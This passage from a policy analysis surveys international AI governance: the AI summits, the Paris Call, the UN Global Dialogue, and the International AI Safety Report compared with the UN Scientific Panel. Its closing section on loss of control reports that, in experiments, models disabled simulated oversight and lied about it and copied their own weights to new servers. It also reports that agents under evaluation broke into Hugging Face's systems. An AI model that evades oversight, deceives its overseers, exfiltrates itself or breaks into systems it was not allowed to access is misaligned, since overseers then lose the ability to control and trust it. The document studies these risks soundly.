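The statement said little about safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and added, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The companies' deadline had fallen the day before, but the governments did not record which companies had met it. They also agreed no shared thresholds, so the plan their ministers had made in Seoul for this summit failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Trade unions and campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley, for nearly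 the opposite reason.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The American government did not explain its objections to the text in detail, but Vice President JD Vance had described its position to the summit. He said he had come to talk about opportunity and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and criticised European rules that burdened American technology companies.

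A British government spokesperson said that the UK agreed with much of the statement but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans.

The two governments gave nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to governing AI internationally, while Britain complained that the statement did too little on governance. The British argument would be stronger if Britain's own Bletchley declaration had been clearer about governance, but that declaration had at least dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the Paris statement hardly touched on. Twice as many countries backed the Paris statement as had backed the Bletchley declaration, but they no longer included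 the United States, where most frontier developers are based, or Britain, which had founded the summit series.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series held in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government wanted to steer the discussion towards what AI could do for poorer countries and who has access to computing power, data and skills.

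India announced that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a total equal to less than half of the UN's membership. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it, which had not happened at a summit since Bletchley.

The declaration covers seven areas, among them access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Safety comes under "secure and trusted AI", where the signatories describe secure and robust AI as a basis for public trust and refer to technical solutions and voluntary, industry-led measures. They also take note of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone may use. The signatories set no thresholds and ask for no particular test before a model's release.

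Several frontier developers and Indian AI companies made a separate set of promises in New Delhi. They agreed to publish aggregated data about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. These promises are useful, but they do not limit what a company may build or release.

The United States signed the declaration without changing its position on AI governance. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser and the head of the US delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could sign because the declaration was entirely voluntary and created nothing resembling global governance. India had won back American support, but only with a text that almost nobody could object to.

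### The Paris Call, November 2026

France took up frontier AI again nine months later, outside the summit series. On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, who joined in person and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The list of signatories was still changing when governments began to publish it. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list had a tenth, Sakana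 AI. The call was also backed by civil society groups, including LawZero, which is Yoshua Bengio's organisation, and SaferAI, whose researchers had given the company frameworks low marks.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments. Neither list includes any ASEAN member or the EU as a body.

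The signatories made three sets of promises. The first was for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository, which would let outsiders compare different companies' tests.

The second set concerns responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

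Under the third, companies and governments are to warn one another about serious incidents. The warnings cover cyberattacks, cases where developers lose control of an AI system, and early signs of serious harm. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for sharing them would help.

The call quickly drew criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, which said it was too weak, and from Stanciuc, who pointed to the absence of shared risk limits. The text supports their criticism. It sets no deadline for creating the framework, the repository or the shutdown mechanisms. Developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that allows little testing today could continue to do so and still comply.

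The Paris Call is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important respect, because no developer promises in it to stop at a threshold. It is stronger in adding a shutdown promise, protection for whistleblowers, and attention to the removal of safeguards from open models, which the signatories call "abliteration". It also deals openly with loss of control, which the earlier Paris statement left out.

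The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits four predecessors with laying the groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's AI meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. The list omits the two largest summits, Macron's own in February 2025 and the one in New Delhi. When France sought commitments on frontier AI, it used Seoul as its model rather than either of these.

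### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government set the summit's direction in August 2026, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a source of innovation, prosperity and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using AI reliably and responsibly. The government also wants to draw on Swiss science, business and diplomacy in the international debate.

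Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the CERN particle physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, is in overall charge as the government's delegate. She will help shape the themes, recruit senior participants and encourage any initiatives that come out of the meeting. Her background is relevant because at CERN many governments share the cost of research that none would do alone. The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, together with the foreign and economic ministries.

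The government expects to spend almost 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit. It will accept sponsors, but says they may not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results. The rule is sensible, since critics of the summits have complained about the influence of large technology companies since Bletchley. But it covers only sponsorship, and companies can still shape a voluntary commitment by deciding whether to sign it.

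Geneva is the summit's most obvious link with the UN. The ITU has its headquarters there, and the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance met in the city in July 2026. At that meeting, Swiss environment minister Albert Rösti argued that AI governance must put people at the centre and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). International organisations will take part in the summit along with governments, scientists, companies and civil society. However, Swiss federal departments are preparing the summit, so the UN's influence will depend on how Gianotti and her colleagues choose to involve the UN bodies in Geneva.

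### Whether a longer guest list weakened the promises

As more of the UN's members took part in the summits, the summits covered more of the UN's subjects and their promises on frontier AI became vaguer. The table compares the texts.

| Meeting | Governments behind the widest text | Most specific promise on frontier AI | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Government-backed testing before and after release | China, from the testing plan |
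| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Companies' thresholds, and a promise to stop if safeguards fail | China |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None beyond noting earlier commitments | US, UK |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Voluntary sharing of tools and better testing across languages | More than half of UN members |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 countries | Shutdown mechanisms and published test results | US, China, Google, Meta |

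The pattern is there, but five meetings are a small sample and other things changed between them. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government probably would not have signed a strong safety text even with only ten other countries. The hosts also had different aims. Macron wanted investment and Modi wanted access to AI for developing countries, and each would probably have played down frontier risks whoever was invited.

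The host's choice of subject seems to have weakened the company promises more than the number of countries did. Governments did not have to agree on these promises, so twenty companies could have promised to respect thresholds in New Delhi, with 88 governments present, as easily as in Seoul. India asked them for something else. The number of countries probably mattered more for the declarations, since each additional signatory is another government that can reject a sentence.

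Keeping the group small did not guarantee strong promises either. Only nine governments, most of them close allies, had signed the Paris Call by the day after the meeting, yet it has no deadlines or thresholds. The US government was absent, but several American companies attended and did not offer to repeat their Seoul promises.

There is a good case that the series had to widen anyway. A pandemic or cyberattack that began with a misused model would spread across borders, but the countries at Bletchley had no mandate to decide for the rest of the UN's members which risks were worth taking. Governments also have little reason to enforce standards written without them, and open models can run in any country with enough computers. For many governments that were not at Bletchley, the most pressing AI problem is having too little of it, so a summit that only warned about models built in California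 would have given them few reasons to come.

Some of what the newer members wanted also improves safety. Developers mostly test safeguards in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in another language. The New Delhi promise to test in more languages addresses this problem. A meeting of rich countries might not have prioritized it.

Legitimacy is a reason to invite more governments and hear their concerns, but it doesn't explain why the shared thresholds had to be dropped. A host can let every participant sign a broad declaration and ask the few countries with frontier developers to agree on something stricter at the same summit. Britain did roughly this at Bletchley with the declaration and the smaller testing plan.

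## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

While governments held the first four AI summits, the UN was slowly preparing a forum open to all its members. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, 32 months after Guterres launched his AI advisory body. By then the member states had agreed on what it would discuss but had not given it the power to make rules.

### From the advisory body to resolution 79/325

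The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries, all in the G7, had taken part in every initiative, while 118, mostly developing countries, had taken part in none. The report used this gap to argue for a larger UN role.

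"Governing AI for Humanity", the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building AI skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisory body also considered an international AI agency but thought it was too early to create one.

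Within days, on 22 September 2024, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that covers internet access, data, online safety and AI. In it they committed to carrying out the first two ideas, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries.

The details took another 11 months. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets the terms for both bodies, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The advisers had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, but the Assembly settled on once. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the dialogue's meetings as discussions without binding outputs, after which the co-chairs write a summary.

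The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western governments that have usually dominated such forums. This interpretation is only partly convincing, since Estonia belongs to the EU and NATO.

### Two days in Geneva

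The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion. The co-chairs grouped them into four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the AI divides between countries, including skills, computing power and open-source models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the interoperability of different approaches to governing it
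- human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight

Frontier AI, for which Britain had started the summits, was not a separate theme, but Guterres raised it. He named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). According to a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who co-chaired the third theme, recalled the next day that he had also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them.

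The dialogue drew over 3,000 people from 163 national delegations and more than 1,000 organisations, and over 60 of them were ministers, according to the co-chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The higher figures also in circulation, 4,200 people and about 170 countries, probably come from the closing ceremony, where the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, gave the number of people who had registered.

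The co-chairs published their summary in September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, sets out the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development, as long as governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
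3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on this together.

These are the co-chairs' observations about what they heard, which is a weaker kind of agreement than a text that governments have signed. The list of four areas leaves out Guterres' common baselines for frontier systems and contains no bans. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups had asked for red lines in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical or biological threats.

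The co-chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, quotes the phrase. These three issues make up most of what a real agreement would have to settle.

### Human rights and access to AI

Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the EU and its member states. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, he described an approach based on international human rights, with regulation only where the risk is too high. He offered to share the EU's experience and admitted that "we don't know everything". He didn't ask anyone to copy the AI Act, although EU officials had toured Asia in 2023 hoping other governments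 would do so.

EU member states differed on how far global AI governance should go. The Austrian representative wanted a binding global framework, saying "Good intentions do not stop harm. Rules do." The Dutch minister preferred interoperability, which she said did not mean "one rulebook for the world".

Uruguay delivered a joint statement for China and the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China at the UN. They called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). They wanted permanent support for building AI capacity, voluntary financing for that support, a Dialogue that leads to practical help, and better coordination within the UN. They also asked for respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning each country's freedom to choose its own policies.

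*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that the Group of 77's statement does not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their statements. The analysis concludes that governments disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

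The statements differ on human rights, but the split isn't simply between rich and poor countries. The joint statement that Uruguay delivered for a group of more than 130 governments and China didn't mention human rights, but neither did Japan's. Uruguay mentioned them in its own statement, and India and Indonesia, both members of the group, also supported them in theirs. The joint statement may have left them out only because it was limited to what the whole group could agree to say. Few governments seem to object to mentioning human rights, since the co-chairs listed them as an area of convergence. Governments disagree more about whether human rights should lead to legal limits on AI.

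Several Southeast Asian ministers emphasised practical cooperation. Indonesia's Meutya Hafid asked for "interoperability, not uniformity" and described her country's position as "capacity before compliance", meaning that countries need skills and computing power before others expect them to follow demanding rules. Thailand's minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to trust in AI and offered his country as a sandbox where governments could jointly try out ways of governing AI. Josephine Teo, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, described Singapore's work with international standards bodies on a common method for testing generative AI.

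ASEAN's secretary-general sounded keener on global rules than Indonesia did, but his speech is weak evidence that ASEAN would support binding ones. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, delivered in Shanghai 11 days after the Dialogue, Kao (2026) warned that AI would become harder to steer the longer it developed "without universal rules". He also praised the Geneva Dialogue for its focus on concrete action. ASEAN cannot take a common position without its members, and Indonesia had told the Dialogue that a one-size-fits-all approach was neither realistic nor fair.

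Access to AI was much easier to agree on. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Dialogue that 27% of working-age people in richer countries use AI, compared with 15% in poorer ones, and that the gap was widening. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! think access is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments, because it fits the UN's long-standing work on development.

Governments agreed less than it appears, though, because they had different kinds of access in mind. Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed a global fund for AI, which would give poorer countries more say over what they buy or build. Britain described its own aid programme, which supports 13 AI laboratories and tools in more than 40 African languages. The United States wanted partner countries to adopt "the full AI stack" from American companies, from chips to applications. Russia offered to share its experience of training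 models on national values. A government that receives help from one of these suppliers may gain access to AI but become dependent on someone else's models. The Group of 77 shared this concern and said the next divide would be over the capacity to develop, adapt and govern the technology.

### The "Dialogue of Dialogues"

On the second afternoon, the organisers held a plenary session called "Dialogue of Dialogues" to draw together the discussions on the four themes and explore how separate AI initiatives could support one another. The co-chairs had described a similar aim in a draft plan for the Dialogue, which was to connect existing efforts and promote coherence "where feasible", according to UNECA's *Global Dialogue draft theme and structures*.

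Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said the UN's one unparalleled advantage was "the legitimacy of its universality", since no other institution could bring 193 countries into one conversation. He expected the G7, the G20 and various summits to continue their own work, and thought the UN could be a "reference point" for them. Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said at the closing ceremony that the task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them".

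Finlay made the most specific proposals. She suggested linking the evidence from the UN Scientific Panel, other international safety reports and the network of AI safety institutes. She also wanted a shared minimum baseline for AI governance that would build on the G7's Hiroshima process and the pledges companies made at the summits. Her co-chair, the Costa Rican minister Paula Bogantes, called for common definitions, shared evaluation methods and ways to report incidents, so that countries could learn from one another's failures.

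These would be useful jobs for a universal forum. If a company has already promised at the Seoul summit to publish its safety thresholds, the UN could record whether it has complied and help governments outside the summits use the information, without renegotiating the promise. But the session assigned nobody to do this. The main speakers were Iceland's president, Microsoft's president and a civil society representative, followed by a panel with Ryder, a Namibian minister and two people from non-profits. None of them was there to represent the OECD, the G7 or the summit series, which the UN was offering to connect.

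Child protection shows why the offer is still worth pursuing. The G7's talks that summer, under French leadership, had produced commitments on designing AI to suit children's ages and acting together against AI-generated abuse material. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes these as part of a move towards an interoperable framework among advanced economies. In Geneva, Guterres proposed a separate child safety pledge. The two could reinforce each other if the UN built on the G7's work and extended it to more countries. If the UN started from scratch, companies would face two sets of similar promises.

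The UN also has to coordinate its own agencies. At the Dialogue, UNESCO presented a count of 623 initiatives for building AI capacity, run by 66 UN bodies. Only 87 initiatives, or about one in seven, involved more than one body. Ryder acknowledged that keeping the UN system coherent was a challenge. The UN's digital, development and cultural agencies have responded with a shared online directory of their programmes. This should make overlaps easier to find, but it won't by itself lead agencies to drop projects.

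### The American objection

The United States attended the Dialogue but did not argue that the UN should govern AI. Its representative, Katie Strickland, said governments could help by using AI themselves and by building public trust. On security, she argued that companies understood the state and direction of AI development and that government was not as well informed. She therefore called voluntary cooperation between the two "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new challenges without stifling innovation.

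She favoured dealing with other countries through bilateral diplomacy and the spread of American technology. Her statement did not mention a role for the UN before her time ran out. This is consistent with Kratsios's speech at the New Delhi summit five months earlier, which rejected global governance of AI altogether. But the US had let the Assembly adopt resolution 79/325 by consensus, and it sent a speaker to Geneva. The US therefore appears willing to discuss AI at the UN as long as the UN doesn't try to direct it.

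Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with Strickland that companies knew far more than governments about how capable and safe their systems were, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He saw this gap as a danger because competition was pushing companies to move faster than even some of their own leaders wanted. He thought international pressure could help them slow down together.

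The American argument is strongest on speed, because a forum that meets once a year will struggle to respond to a new model or a sudden security problem, whereas a government can telephone a company the same day. The argument is weaker on reliability, since eight signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published the promised safety framework by December 2025 and other governments could not force them to.

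### China's plan for its own organisation

China supports the UN's work on AI and also wants a new institution. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Li argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a broadly agreed framework. He also warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise AI. China says the organisation would help developing countries share in the technology, while the UN would remain the main channel for global governance.

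China's ambassador Jia Guide spoke about bridging AI divides at the Geneva Dialogue, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). China also supported the Group of 77's joint statement, which calls the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI. So its position at the UN and its plan for a new organisation appeal to the same audience, mainly governments that want more AI than they have.

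Ten days after the Dialogue closed, China opened the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote address, and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Thailand had sent its digital minister to the Dialogue in Geneva. The difference in rank suggests that the UN has a serious competitor for governments' attention, though a prime minister may have many reasons to visit China. In his Shanghai speech, Kao called for closer coordination between ASEAN and China on standards, capacity-building, cross-border data and safety norms.

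The new organisation could help or hinder the UN, depending on what it does. If it mostly trained officials and shared computing power, it could provide support that the Dialogue has discussed but cannot fund. If it also wrote technical standards, its members might arrive at the UN with their positions already fixed. Governments could also take some questions, such as those about human rights, to Shanghai because they expected an easier discussion there.

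### Barbados and the 2027 deadlines

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres went further, calling on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

This went well beyond what governments had asked the Dialogue to produce. A framework for managing risks would have to specify which risks need common rules, and independent oversight would need someone with the right to check whether governments and companies were following them. The Secretary-General can propose both, but states would have to agree to them. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the persuading.

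The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the president of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to co-chair it. South Korea hosted the second AI summit, and its science minister called at Bletchley for an international AI organisation under the UN. Its ambassador, Jihoon Cha, should therefore be well placed to explain each forum's work to participants in the other. The timing also helps, because the 2027 summit in Geneva is seven weeks after the Dialogue.

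The co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors in 2026, who could simply report that views differed. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the new co-chairs must hold consultations for governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, two months before Guterres's deadline.

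Governments could reach a common understanding that child safety, testing and AI capacity are priorities without saying what anyone must do about them. That would satisfy the mandate's wording but bring Guterres's framework little closer. For the framework to meet his deadline, governments would need to start negotiating its contents before the September review, and the US would have to accept a kind of global oversight it has repeatedly opposed.

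### Universality, speed and enforcement

The Dialogue has already widened participation in international talks on AI governance. Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, whereas 28 countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The numbers aren't fully comparable, because attending a meeting is easier than signing a declaration. But many of the governments in Geneva had played no part in earlier AI agreements, and the co-chairs' summary included their concerns about infrastructure, languages and computing power.

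The meeting was open to everyone, but some people could not attend or speak. Linda Bonyo, who runs the African organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chaired the human rights theme, said that two invited participants had missed the meeting because Switzerland refused them visas. The organisers also ran out of time and ended the government statements before every country on the list had spoken. Those that did speak had only a few minutes each and little chance to answer one another.

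The Dialogue's slow pace is a more basic problem. Tallinn told the closing panel that important AI developments were already arriving every quarter and would soon come monthly or weekly, which a yearly meeting could not match. The UN took almost two years to get from the Compact's promise of a dialogue to the first session. More frequent meetings would help, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a deeper obstacle is that governments and companies don't agree on the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. A smaller group could settle some of those questions faster by leaving out the governments that disagree.

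The Dialogue lacks enforcement because the General Assembly's powers are limited, so redesigning it would not help. Governments could negotiate a treaty instead. Austria wants binding rules, and Bahrain is working with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, on a study for a global AI treaty. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so it would miss most frontier developers if the US and China stayed out. Negotiators would probably have to accept weak terms to get both countries to join.

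Emma Theofelus, Namibia's technology minister, proposed a goal that the UN could reach sooner. She wanted a shared but flexible framework to be ready by the New York meeting, so that smaller countries could use it as a model for their own laws and institutions. The UN would not have to enforce it, because national parliaments and regulators could. Such laws could cover how hospitals, banks and public offices use AI. They would do much less to control how companies train frontier models abroad, unless the companies' home governments adopted similar rules.

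## The two international scientific reports on AI

The summit series and the UN each have a group of scientists who assess AI for governments. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN Scientific Panel, formally the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Global Dialogue opened. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

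### Who writes them and who pays

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Safety Report's secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley Park, 2023 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, 2025 |
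| Authors | Bengio and more than 30 writers | 40 experts; the Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them |
| Government comments | Nominees of 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD review a draft | The Assembly hears from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| Scope | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Timetable | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs |
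| Support | British government and Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

Governments cannot change the text of either report. The 2026 Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writing team had full discretion and that government nominees gave "technical feedback only". Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also reviewed the draft, so they could comment on an assessment of their own products.

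*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of nominating countries at 29. They include China but not the United States. The ASEAN countries among them are Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore, the same three that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The UN's open competition for seats on its panel drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Ten are from the EU, eight from Africa and two from ASEAN countries.

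Governments had argued over how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. The co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, but they don't need its approval. Governments agreed more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its members have their main jobs at large American ones.

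In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names three governments and one private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, as its donors. Britain probably pays a large part of the Safety Report's costs, since it supplies much of the secretariat and owns the copyright.

In September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The panel should disclose such ties, but they don't seem to have made it lenient. Four days before Ahmed's article, the panel published a severe assessment of an incident at OpenAI.

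### The vote on the UN panel's members

When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

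The US argued that the panel overreached the UN's mandate, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter.

The American objection came late, six months after the US had let the Assembly create the panel by consensus. The panel also seems unable to govern anything, since it only summarises research and may not prescribe policy. The objection makes more sense if the US was worried about what other governments might do with the findings.

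The vote did not stop the panel, but it means the US government has not supported either report. This is a practical problem because American companies build most frontier models. The UN panel found that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share, and the US government is better placed than any other to ask for more.

### The seven domains of the UN report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorts its findings into seven domains:

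1. **AI science, advances and trajectories.** AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting autonomously, and methods for testing it are not keeping pace.
2. **Societal applications.** Systems built for one task have brought measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and patients benefited because a care network was already there to treat them.
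3. **Economic implications.** Productivity gains depend on investment in skills, data and new ways of working. Forecasts of the overall effect differ by a factor of ten, and it is unclear who will receive the gains.
4. **Security, systems and environmental implications.** Attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Data centres' demand for energy and water is growing.
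5. **Human rights, information and democracy.** Further training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and its false claims persuade people as well as its true ones.
6. **Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety.** AI performs well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. Many people use chatbots for mental health advice although the evidence on safety is far behind.
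7. **Management, governance and reliability.** More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work.

The Safety Report has a much narrower scope. Its 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy.

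The Safety Report has a narrower scope and goes into more detail, with almost 150 pages before its glossary and references, while the UN report covers seven domains in about 40. An official deciding how to test a frontier model would learn more from the Safety Report, though the UN report would be more informative for a health minister.

### Two assessments of losing control

The difference in depth is clearest on the risk that people will lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on it and cite more than 60 works. They define loss of control as a situation in which no one controls the AI systems and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability and a setting that allowed it to.

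Much of the reports' evidence comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers.

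Other tests were more reassuring. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. To copy themselves and survive a shutdown, models would need to pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers, and they could not do this reliably.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that "current AI systems do not pose immediate loss of control risks". It also reported that experts disagree widely. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. Yoshua Bengio sounded more worried in an interview with Transformer at the launch, where he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

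Five months later, the UN panel wrote more bluntly that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight mechanisms are "unable to adequately manage this". The main passage does not define loss of control or cite any research. Elsewhere the panel cites studies of deception and of models that detect when they are being tested. But it supports its claim that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped with a 2015 paper, which predates every current AI system.

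The panel also leaves out the experts who think loss of control is implausible, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its warning may well be right, but a sceptical official would find the Safety Report's argument much easier to check.

The Safety Report's February judgement came into doubt in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the break-in the subject of its first thematic brief, released on 21 September. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". He and his colleagues had listed nearly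 the same three conditions in the Safety Report.

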